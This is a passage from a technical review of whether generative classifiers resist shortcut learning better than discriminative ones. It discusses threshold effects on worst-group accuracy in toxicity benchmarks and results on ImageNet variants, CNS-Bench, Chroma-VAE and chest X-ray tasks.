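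Differences in group definitions probably explain little of the 25-point gap. The official benchmark has groups for LGBTQ people and for "other religions", while Kasa and colleagues list gay or lesbian people and Jewish people, which are narrower categories with fewer comments. The lowest score among smaller groups tends to be lower and noisier, but this affects every classifier in the comparison.

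**Model selection** could matter a great deal. Class-balanced accuracy gives half of the total weight to the 11% of comments that are toxic, so it favors models that label more comments toxic. Weighted F1 weights each class by its size, so it favors models that get non-toxic comments right.

The class prior may also bias the classifier against "toxic". Kasa and colleagues' formula for the generative score sums log-probabilities starting with the label token. If their code does the same, and the model's probabilities for that token match the label frequencies in the training set, the score includes the class prior, which lowers the log-odds of "toxic" by about 2.1. But they describe the rule as assuming equally common classes, which would require leaving the label token out of the sum.

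The average accuracies confirm that the two generative classifiers effectively use different thresholds for labeling a comment toxic. Kasa and colleagues' 120-million-parameter model is wrong on 10% of comments, so at most 10% of comments can be false positives. Li and colleagues' model is wrong on about 20%. If it caught at least half of the toxic comments, as its worst-group accuracy suggests, more than 14% of all comments were false positives. Li and colleagues' model labels comments toxic much more readily, which raises accuracy on toxic groups whether or not the model relies on identity.

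Training is the other difference that could reverse the result. Kasa and colleagues use a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for every language model, including those trained from scratch. This is close to the 10⁻⁵ that Koh and colleagues used to fine-tune a pretrained model, and it may be too low for training from scratch. Only about 30,000 training comments are toxic, so an undertrained GPT-2 could predict words less well after the "toxic" token because it has seen that token less often. A small deficit per word would add up over a long comment and favour the "non-toxic" label. That would also explain why the smallest model labels every comment "non-toxic".

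Differences in thresholds and training could together explain why one generative classifier beat its discriminative baseline and the other lost to its own. The pseudo-generative results are harder to reconcile. Neither experiment adds a separate prior to these models, and their average accuracies are nearly equal (91.7% for Li and colleagues, 92.1% for Kasa and colleagues at 120 million parameters), but their worst-group accuracies are 35.4% and 54.0%, respectively.

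A difference in threshold could still explain the result, because average accuracy barely changes with the threshold when one class is rare. The made-up scores used earlier for the class prior had a standard deviation of 2 and means of +2 for toxic comments and −2 for the others. With those scores, thresholds of 1.4 and 2.9 both give an average accuracy of 92%, but accuracy on toxic comments is 62% at 1.4 and 33% at 2.9. It is unclear why the two models would have had different thresholds. If anything, the selection rules would have favored the opposite result, since selecting for class-balanced accuracy favors a lower threshold.

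### How one group can decide the ranking

Worst-group accuracy on this benchmark is the lowest of sixteen group accuracies, and the worst group varies by classifier. Koh and colleagues' ERM classifier did worst on toxic comments about other religions (57.4% accuracy), which it often labeled non-toxic. A classifier in *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) did worst on non-toxic comments that mention Black people (44.0%), which it mostly labeled toxic.

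Changing the threshold alone can switch between them. Koh and colleagues trained another classifier to balance its losses on toxic and non-toxic comments, and reported its accuracy on all sixteen groups. Its accuracy was lowest on toxic comments about Christians (69.2%) and on non-toxic comments about Black people (72.2%). If scores in each group follow a normal distribution with the same spread, moving the threshold would have the following effect.

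| Threshold moved by | Toxic, Christian | Non-toxic, Black | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 standard deviation (more comments labelled toxic) | 93% | 34% | 34% |
| −0.5 | 84% | 54% | 54% |
| 0 | 69% | 72% | 69% |
| +0.5 | 50% | 86% | 50% |
| +1 (fewer comments labelled toxic) | 31% | 94% | 31% |

The model's scores and any use it makes of identity are the same in every row, but worst-group accuracy ranges from 31% to 69%. That range covers nearly all the results that the two papers disagree about.

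This classifier does seem to use identity as a shortcut. It is less accurate on non-toxic comments about Black people than on non-toxic comments about Christians, but more accurate on toxic comments about Black people (79.6%) than on toxic comments about Christians. We would expect this if mentioning Black people pushes the score towards "toxic". The pattern is visible in the separate group scores but not in their minimum.

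*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) shows the same problem in a comparison of real classifiers. Its method has a language model propose surface patterns in the text, each written as a small program that can check any comment. The method keeps the patterns that correlate with a label, then edits comments to remove them and tests whether the classifier's prediction changes. On CivilComments, it found ten patterns, which covered six of the eight identities, without access to identity labels. A simpler baseline picks the ten single words most closely associated with a label. All ten were insults, and none referred to an identity.

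Ravuru and Srivastava tested both sets of patterns with a training method called product of experts, which pairs the classifier with a simple model that uses only the patterns, to make the classifier less likely to learn them. Worst-group accuracy over three seeds was 69.3% with the insult list and 66.0% with the other set. The insult list's higher score is odd, because its patterns have no connection to identity and the measure is meant to detect reliance on identity.

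Ravuru and Srivastava note that the ranking reflects which group happens to be worst for each method. Compared with the average of three simpler baselines, the *UNMASK* version was more accurate on all eight non-toxic groups, by 0.1 to 6.1 points, and less accurate on all eight toxic groups, by 0.9 to 5.9 points. Average accuracy over the sixteen groups was 77.6% for the *UNMASK* version, 78.1% for the insult list and 77.7% for plain ERM, though ERM's worst-group accuracy was only 59.0%.

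They interpret the pattern as stronger suppression of the link between identity and toxicity, which reduces false alarms but increases missed abuse. The gains were largest for comments about Black and LGBTQ people, which supports this interpretation. But accuracy moved in the same direction for comments about men and women, the two identities that the discovered patterns didn't cover, so part of the effect is probably a general shift towards predicting "non-toxic".

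Neither Li and colleagues nor Kasa and colleagues report their classifiers' accuracy on each of the sixteen groups. Without those numbers, a lower worst-group accuracy could mean that a classifier relies more on identity, has a different threshold, or is less accurate on toxic comments in general.

### An experiment that would decide

The test would train one architecture from scratch in three ways, with the label first, with the label last, and with a loss on the label alone. Li and colleagues already use this design. The test needs separate tuning for each version, at least five seeds, and saved scores for every test comment, so that the same models can be evaluated with and without the class prior.

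The analysis should then remove the effect of the threshold. A simple way is to set each model's threshold so that all models label the same share of comments toxic, and then compare all sixteen groups. Another is to use measures that don't depend on a threshold. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) proposes several for this kind of data, based on AUC, the probability that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random non-toxic one.

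The most useful of these here is BPSN ("background positive, subgroup negative") AUC, which compares toxic comments that don't mention a given identity with non-toxic comments that do. If a mention of Muslims pushes scores towards "toxic", harmless comments about Muslims will often score higher than insults that don't mention them, and this AUC will fall. Its counterpart, BNSP AUC, falls when a mention pushes scores in the other direction. Adding a class prior raises or lowers every score by the same amount, so it changes neither measure.

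If generative classifiers rely less on identity, they should have higher AUCs on these measures than the other two versions, and still do better in the sixteen groups at matched thresholds. If Kasa and colleagues are right, the label-first model should do worse on both. If the conflict comes from thresholds, the three versions should have similar AUCs, and most of the differences in worst-group accuracy should disappear.

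An experimenter could measure the shortcut even more directly by replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" in harmless comments and recording how often the predicted label changes, again with matched thresholds. The same test would work on the movie reviews, because a language model can rewrite each original sentence in either style.

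## Image shifts and model designs where the advantage shrinks or reverses

The generative classifiers of Li and colleagues had their largest leads on Waterbirds and Camelyon17. Photographs can change in many other ways, and a shortcut can be much simpler than the backgrounds in Waterbirds. On other test sets, and with other generative models, the results range from a large advantage to a clear loss.

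### Variants of ImageNet

A 2023 study introduced Diffusion Classifier and tested it on several alternatives to the standard ImageNet test set. The classifier used DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model that generates an image of a given ImageNet class, and scored each class 250 times per image. The baselines were four ResNets and three vision transformers (ViTs), which process an image as a sequence of patches. All eight models were trained only on ImageNet. On ordinary ImageNet images, the diffusion classifier was 77.3% accurate, about the same as a ResNet-50 (77.6%).

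The other test sets were ImageNetV2, with new photographs collected the same way as the originals; ImageNet-A, with photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified; and ObjectNet, with household objects shown at odd angles and in unusual places. The third column below gives the accuracy that a straight line through the seven baselines predicts for a classifier with 77.3% ImageNet accuracy.

| Test set | Diffusion classifier | Predicted from the baselines | Difference | Baselines with 77.6–78.0% on ImageNet |
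|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 64.5% | 65.2% | −0.7 | 63.2–66.8% |
| ObjectNet | 32.3% | 34.1% | −1.8 | 29.9–38.2% |
| ImageNet-A | 19.6% | 3.8% | +15.8 | 0.0–5.2% |

The diffusion classifier shows effective robustness on ImageNet-A but none on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. The differences on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet are close to the sampling error, which is about 1.5 points because the evaluation used only 1,000 images from each to save computation.

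The ImageNet-A result is large but hard to interpret, because the test set excludes photographs that ResNet-50 classified correctly. Suppose two classifiers each recognise 20% of a set of difficult photographs, but not the same ones. If we remove every photograph that the first classifier gets right, it scores 0% on the rest, while the second still scores about 20%. The second looks far more robust, although they were equally good on the original set. ResNet-50 scores 0.0% on ImageNet-A for this reason, and other networks that make similar mistakes also score poorly.

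Selection may not explain the whole lead. The ViTs also differ from ResNet-50, and the best of them reached only 9.4%, despite being four points more accurate than the diffusion classifier on ordinary ImageNet. But the ViTs share a loss function with the ResNets, so their mistakes may resemble a ResNet's more than a diffusion classifier's do. A second test set of photographs that the diffusion classifier misclassified would show how much of the lead comes from selection.

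ObjectNet is the most relevant of the three to shortcuts because its photographers varied each object's background, viewpoint and rotation so that none of these would help to identify it. A classifier that relied less on backgrounds than other classifiers should therefore do comparatively well on ObjectNet, but the diffusion classifier did not.

A classifier built from Stable Diffusion, without training on ImageNet, scored 58.9% on ImageNet and 38.3% on ObjectNet, while a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder scored 58.2% and 40.0%. The two models were trained on different collections of captioned images, so the comparison is loose, but the generative classifier again has no advantage on ObjectNet.

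### Gradual snow and cartoon style

A later test with an ImageNet-trained DiT produced unfavorable results for the diffusion classifier. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) measured how classifiers perform as an image gradually fills with snow or turns into a cartoon. CNS stands for "continuous nuisance shift", where a nuisance changes the image but not its label.

They generated the test images with Stable Diffusion 2.0. To control the severity of a shift, they trained a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, for every combination of class and shift. The generator then uses the weights

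θ* = θ + s · θ_LoRA,

where θ are the original weights and s sets the severity. At s = 0 the picture shows, say, an ordinary jeep, and as s rises to 2.5 the same picture gets more and more snow. The adapter stays off for the first quarter of the denoising steps, which fix the layout, so the jeep keeps roughly its shape and position.

At high severity, the generated images sometimes no longer show the object, so Dünkel and colleagues filtered them with two pretrained encoders, CLIP and DINOv2. In a user study, about 1% of the remaining images did not show the right class. The full benchmark has 192,168 images of 100 ImageNet classes, with eight style changes and six weather changes at six severities, including zero.

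Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 discriminative classifiers on the full benchmark. The diffusion classifier was too slow for that, so they tested it only on snow and cartoon style, at four severities, with at most 20 images per class, severity and shift, for a total of about 12,000 images. They tested a supervised ViT and a masked autoencoder (MAE) on the same subset. The MAE is a ViT that first learns to fill in hidden patches of images and then learns to predict labels. All three models were trained only on ImageNet.

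Accuracy fell by 10.6 points on average for the diffusion classifier, 7 for the supervised ViT and 5 for MAE. The gap widened as the shift became more severe, though Dünkel and colleagues plot this trend without giving figures. They also mention 1,000 images without explaining how that number relates to the 12,000, but even with 1,000, the 3.6-point gap between the diffusion classifier and the ViT would be unlikely to arise by chance.

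If the subset used the standard supervised ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, the diffusion classifier lost to one of the weaker baselines available. Over all 14 shifts, that model had 93% of AlexNet's relative error (the increase in errors caused by the shifts), making it one of the least robust models in the study. A newer training recipe for the same architecture reduced this to 61%.

Like a generative classifier, MAE learns to model images, but it classifies by predicting the label directly. Its result may mean that modeling the input helps a classifier cope with snow even if scoring the image under each label does not. However, DINO and MoCo, which learn from unlabeled images without reconstructing them, were more robust than MAE over the full benchmark, so the benefit isn't specific to generative training.

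### Why snow is a different test from Waterbirds

On Waterbirds, the background is evidence for a particular label. In *CNS-Bench*, snow appears on jeeps, hens and grand pianos alike, and for most classes it favors no label over another. An ideal classifier would therefore ignore it except where it hides the object. Under the finer division of shifts introduced with the benchmarks, this is mainly attribute generalization, not a spurious correlation.

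A classifier can fail on snowy images without using any shortcut, because its training images rarely showed pianos in snow, for example. It can also do well on snowy images while still relying on lake backgrounds to recognize waterbirds. The *CNS-Bench* result is therefore consistent with Li and colleagues' result on Waterbirds, but it contradicts the idea that generative classifiers are more robust to shifts in general.

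A diffusion classifier scores the whole image, so widespread snow could still affect its choice of label. ImageNet has classes, such as "snowplow", whose training images include snow. Suppose, for illustration, that the label "jeep" lowers the error by 5 on the part of the image that shows the jeep, and "snowplow" lowers it by 1 for every tenth of the image that snow covers. The classifier would choose "jeep" at 30% snow (5 versus 3) but "snowplow" at 60% (6 versus 5), even if the whole jeep were still visible.

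Something similar could happen with cartoons. Many classifiers failed suddenly once the cartoon style reached a severity of 1.5, and Dünkel and colleagues suggest that the classifiers may have switched to predicting "comic book", which is also an ImageNet class. If so, a classifier may get a drawing of a hen wrong partly because the label set includes another plausible answer. Dünkel and colleagues don't report separate figures for snow and cartoons, so it is unclear which shift lowered the diffusion classifier's performance more.

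### How far the CNS-Bench result goes

The comparison uses the drop in accuracy, which doesn't fully correct for a difference in starting accuracy. Dünkel and colleagues fitted lines of accuracy with the shift against accuracy without it for 16 supervised ImageNet models, and the slopes ranged from about 0.5 to 2.5, depending on the shift and its severity. With a slope of 2, a classifier that starts 3 points behind should end up 6 points behind. The 3 points this adds to its drop would alone account for most of the gap between the diffusion classifier and the ViT.

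The widening gap may also reflect the diffusion classifier's lower starting accuracy. Dünkel and colleagues plot only one example, graffiti style, at two severities, and the line was steeper at the higher severity. If snow and cartoons follow the same pattern, any classifier with a lower starting accuracy would fall further behind as the shift grew. The paper corrects some other comparisons for starting accuracy, but not this one. Comparing the diffusion classifier with a line at each severity would show whether it is less robust than its starting accuracy predicts.

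The filter could also favor the discriminative models slightly. It removes images that CLIP and DINOv2 no longer associate with the class, and on hand-labeled images it wrongly discarded 12% of the ones that showed the right object. These may be the very images that are hard for a discriminative network. The benchmark has no corresponding filter for images that are hard for a diffusion classifier.

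Other results on style changes favor generative classifiers. The staged diffusion classifier in Chen and colleagues' comparison beat ResNet-50 on sketches. The text-to-image classifiers that Jaini and colleagues tested also did well on altered images, but those models were trained on huge collections of captioned images that probably included many drawings. Whether generative classifiers do better seems to depend on the style, the baseline and the training data, so the cartoon result should not be generalized to all style changes.

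### A generative model that kept a blue patch

*CNS-Bench* has no planted shortcut. *Chroma-VAE* (2022) does, and its generative models failed to resist it. The paper's main models are variational autoencoders (VAEs), with an encoder that turns an image x into a code z and a decoder that reverses this. To turn this into a classifier, the researchers add a small network, or head, that reads the code and predicts the label. Training minimizes

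−Σ [ELBO(x) + λ log p(y | x)],

where the ELBO is the evidence lower bound on log p(x), and λ sets the weight of the classification loss.

This model learns p(x) and p(y | x), whereas Li and colleagues' classifiers learn p(x | y). The head learns from an ordinary discriminative loss, so it can use whichever part of the code predicts the label most easily. The model's failure is therefore weak evidence about class-conditional models. Li and colleagues' pseudo-generative language model likewise gained no robustness from modeling the input.

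The experiment used the CelebA task of recognising blond hair. The researchers put a 10-by-10-pixel blue square on 90% of the training portraits of blond people and on no other training portraits. They then tested each classifier under three conditions, with the square on everyone who was blond, on nobody, or on everyone who was not blond. An appendix adds a class-conditional generative classifier, which is the more relevant case.

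| Classifier | Patch on blond people | No patches | Patch on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 99.8% | 90.9% | 4.5% |
| VAE with a classification head | 99.7% | 89.5% | 4.7% |
| Class-conditional generative classifier | 93.5% | 61.2% | 4.0% |
| Chroma-VAE | 95.6% | 91.8% | 87.2% |
| Reference classifier without the shortcut | 95.6% | 94.6% | 92.1% |

The class-conditional classifier did as badly as ERM when the patch moved to the other class, so the discriminative head can't be the only cause of the failure.

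However, the test is much harsher than Waterbirds. No training portrait shows a patch on someone who isn't blond, so in the training data a patch always means that the person is blond. Even a perfect generative classifier would label every patched portrait "blond". On Waterbirds, the background favors the matching bird type by only 19 to 1, and 240 training images show birds on the mismatched background.

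Scoring every pixel may make the patch harder to ignore. The square has 10 × 10 × 3 = 300 color values, and a model of people without blond hair was trained only on images without the patch in that corner. It could give all 300 values a low probability, even though they all reflect the presence of a single patch.

The class-conditional model was also poor at recognising hair. Without patches, its accuracy was 61.2%, 30 points below ERM's. If the test set has CelebA's usual proportions, answering "not blond" every time would give about 85%. Reliance on the patch can't explain why the model scored lower than that, because a missing patch favors "not blond". The paper doesn't describe the model's architecture separately, and a modern diffusion model might well learn more about hair, but nothing in its training would discourage it from relying on the patch.

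A second experiment weakens the core feature instead, using handwritten digits colored red or green. The digit matches the label 75% of the time, and the color matches it 90% of the time in training. On test data where the link between color and label was reversed, ERM scored 17.8% and the VAE with a head scored 13.2%. This is consistent with the Gaussian analysis, since the shortcut here is more reliable than the core feature.

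### Splitting the code to isolate a shortcut

Chroma-VAE reaches 87.2% by exploiting the shortcut's simplicity to separate it from most of the other information in the image. It divides the latent code into two parts, z₁ and z₂. The decoder uses both to reconstruct the image, but the classification head reads only z₁. Training puts the patch in z₁ because it predicts the label well and takes very little space to record. Most of the other information about the face goes into z₂, because the decoder needs it.

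The researchers then freeze the encoder, discard the first head and train a new classifier on z₂ alone. To check the split, they replace one part of the code with random noise and decode the result. When they keep z₁, the decoder produces many different faces, all with the patch. When they keep z₂, it produces faces that look like the original, some with the patch and some without.

The method was also tested on natural shortcuts and on garments paired with digits. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in percent.

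| Task | Shortcut | ERM | JTT | Chroma-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | Gender | 64.2 / 29.4 | 65.3 / 28.3 | 82.0 / 54.4 |
| Attractiveness | Smiling | 62.5 / 21.5 | 64.7 / 30.0 | 66.9 / 53.1 |
| Coat or dress | Digit beside the garment | 50.4 / 0.6 | 50.6 / 0.8 | 78.5 / 73.8 |
| Pneumonia | Source of the X-ray | 85.0 / 10.3 | 64.2 / 52.3 | 59.9 / 57.8 |

The CelebA scores are not comparable with those from the standard benchmark. In the first three tasks, the researchers removed both minority groups from the training data, so the shortcut predicted every training label correctly. Chroma-VAE benefits from such a shortcut, but JTT can't work in this setting because it relies on repeating misclassified minority examples.

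These gains show that a generative model can help separate a shortcut from the rest of an image when the shortcut is compact. They don't show that scoring p(x | y) is robust, because the finished classifier is discriminative. The researchers doubt that the method would work as well on Waterbirds, where a background of water or forest contains far more information than a blue square.

### Medical images

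The pneumonia task has a shortcut that might occur in a real hospital. Chest X-rays contain traces of the machine that took them, and hospitals differ in how often they diagnose pneumonia. *Chroma-VAE* used 20,000 training images, roughly half from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and half from CheXpert, another large collection. 90% of the NIH images were negative and 90% of the CheXpert images were positive.

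ERM reached 85.0% average accuracy on this task but only 10.3% in its worst group, so it mostly identified where an X-ray came from. Chroma-VAE raised worst-group accuracy to 57.8%, but its average was 59.9%, and random guessing would score about 50% on both measures. It avoided the shortcut but kept little information useful for diagnosing pneumonia. The researchers attribute this to the VAE modeling X-rays too poorly to preserve all the useful detail.

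Diffusion models may do better in that respect. In *Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty* (2025), Favero, Saremi and colleagues built diffusion classifiers for medical images and combined their scores by majority vote. They report accuracy competitive with the best discriminative classifiers on CheXpert and a collection of skin images for detecting melanoma, both for models trained from scratch and for large pretrained ones.

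Their main results cover accuracy, explanations and uncertainty, but not shortcuts. Competitive accuracy is weak evidence about shortcuts, as ERM's 85.0% on the mixed X-rays shows. Training their classifier on that same mixture and measuring its worst-group accuracy would be a direct test. Camelyon17 remains the main evidence that a diffusion classifier can handle images from a new hospital, and even there one larger model did much worse than a smaller one.

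The table rates how well each experiment supports a conclusion about generative image classifiers under the shift in question.

| Type of shift | Study | Result | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs collected the same way (ImageNetV2) | Diffusion Classifier, 2023 | On the trend | Moderate: same training data, but one model and 1,000 images |
| Unusual angles and places (ObjectNet) | Diffusion Classifier, 2023 | On the trend or slightly below | Moderate, for the same reasons |
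| Photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified (ImageNet-A) | Diffusion Classifier, 2023 | About 16 points above the trend | Weak to moderate: the selection works against similar networks |
| Gradual snow and cartoon style | Dünkel and colleagues | Larger drop than a ViT or MAE, and a gap that grows with severity | Moderate for the larger drop, weak for lower effective robustness |
| Patch moved to the other class | *Chroma-VAE*, class-conditional model | Shortcut kept, 4.0% accuracy | Weak for diffusion models: a poor model and no counterexamples in training |
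| Reversed link between color and label | *Chroma-VAE*, VAE with a head | Shortcut kept, 13.2% accuracy | Weak for p(x \| y): the head is discriminative |
| X-ray source no longer matches the diagnosis | *Chroma-VAE*, split code | Worst group up 47.5 points, average down 25.1 | Weak for p(x \| y): the final classifier is discriminative |
| No shortcut test reported (chest X-rays and skin images) | Favero and colleagues | Competitive accuracy | None on shortcuts |
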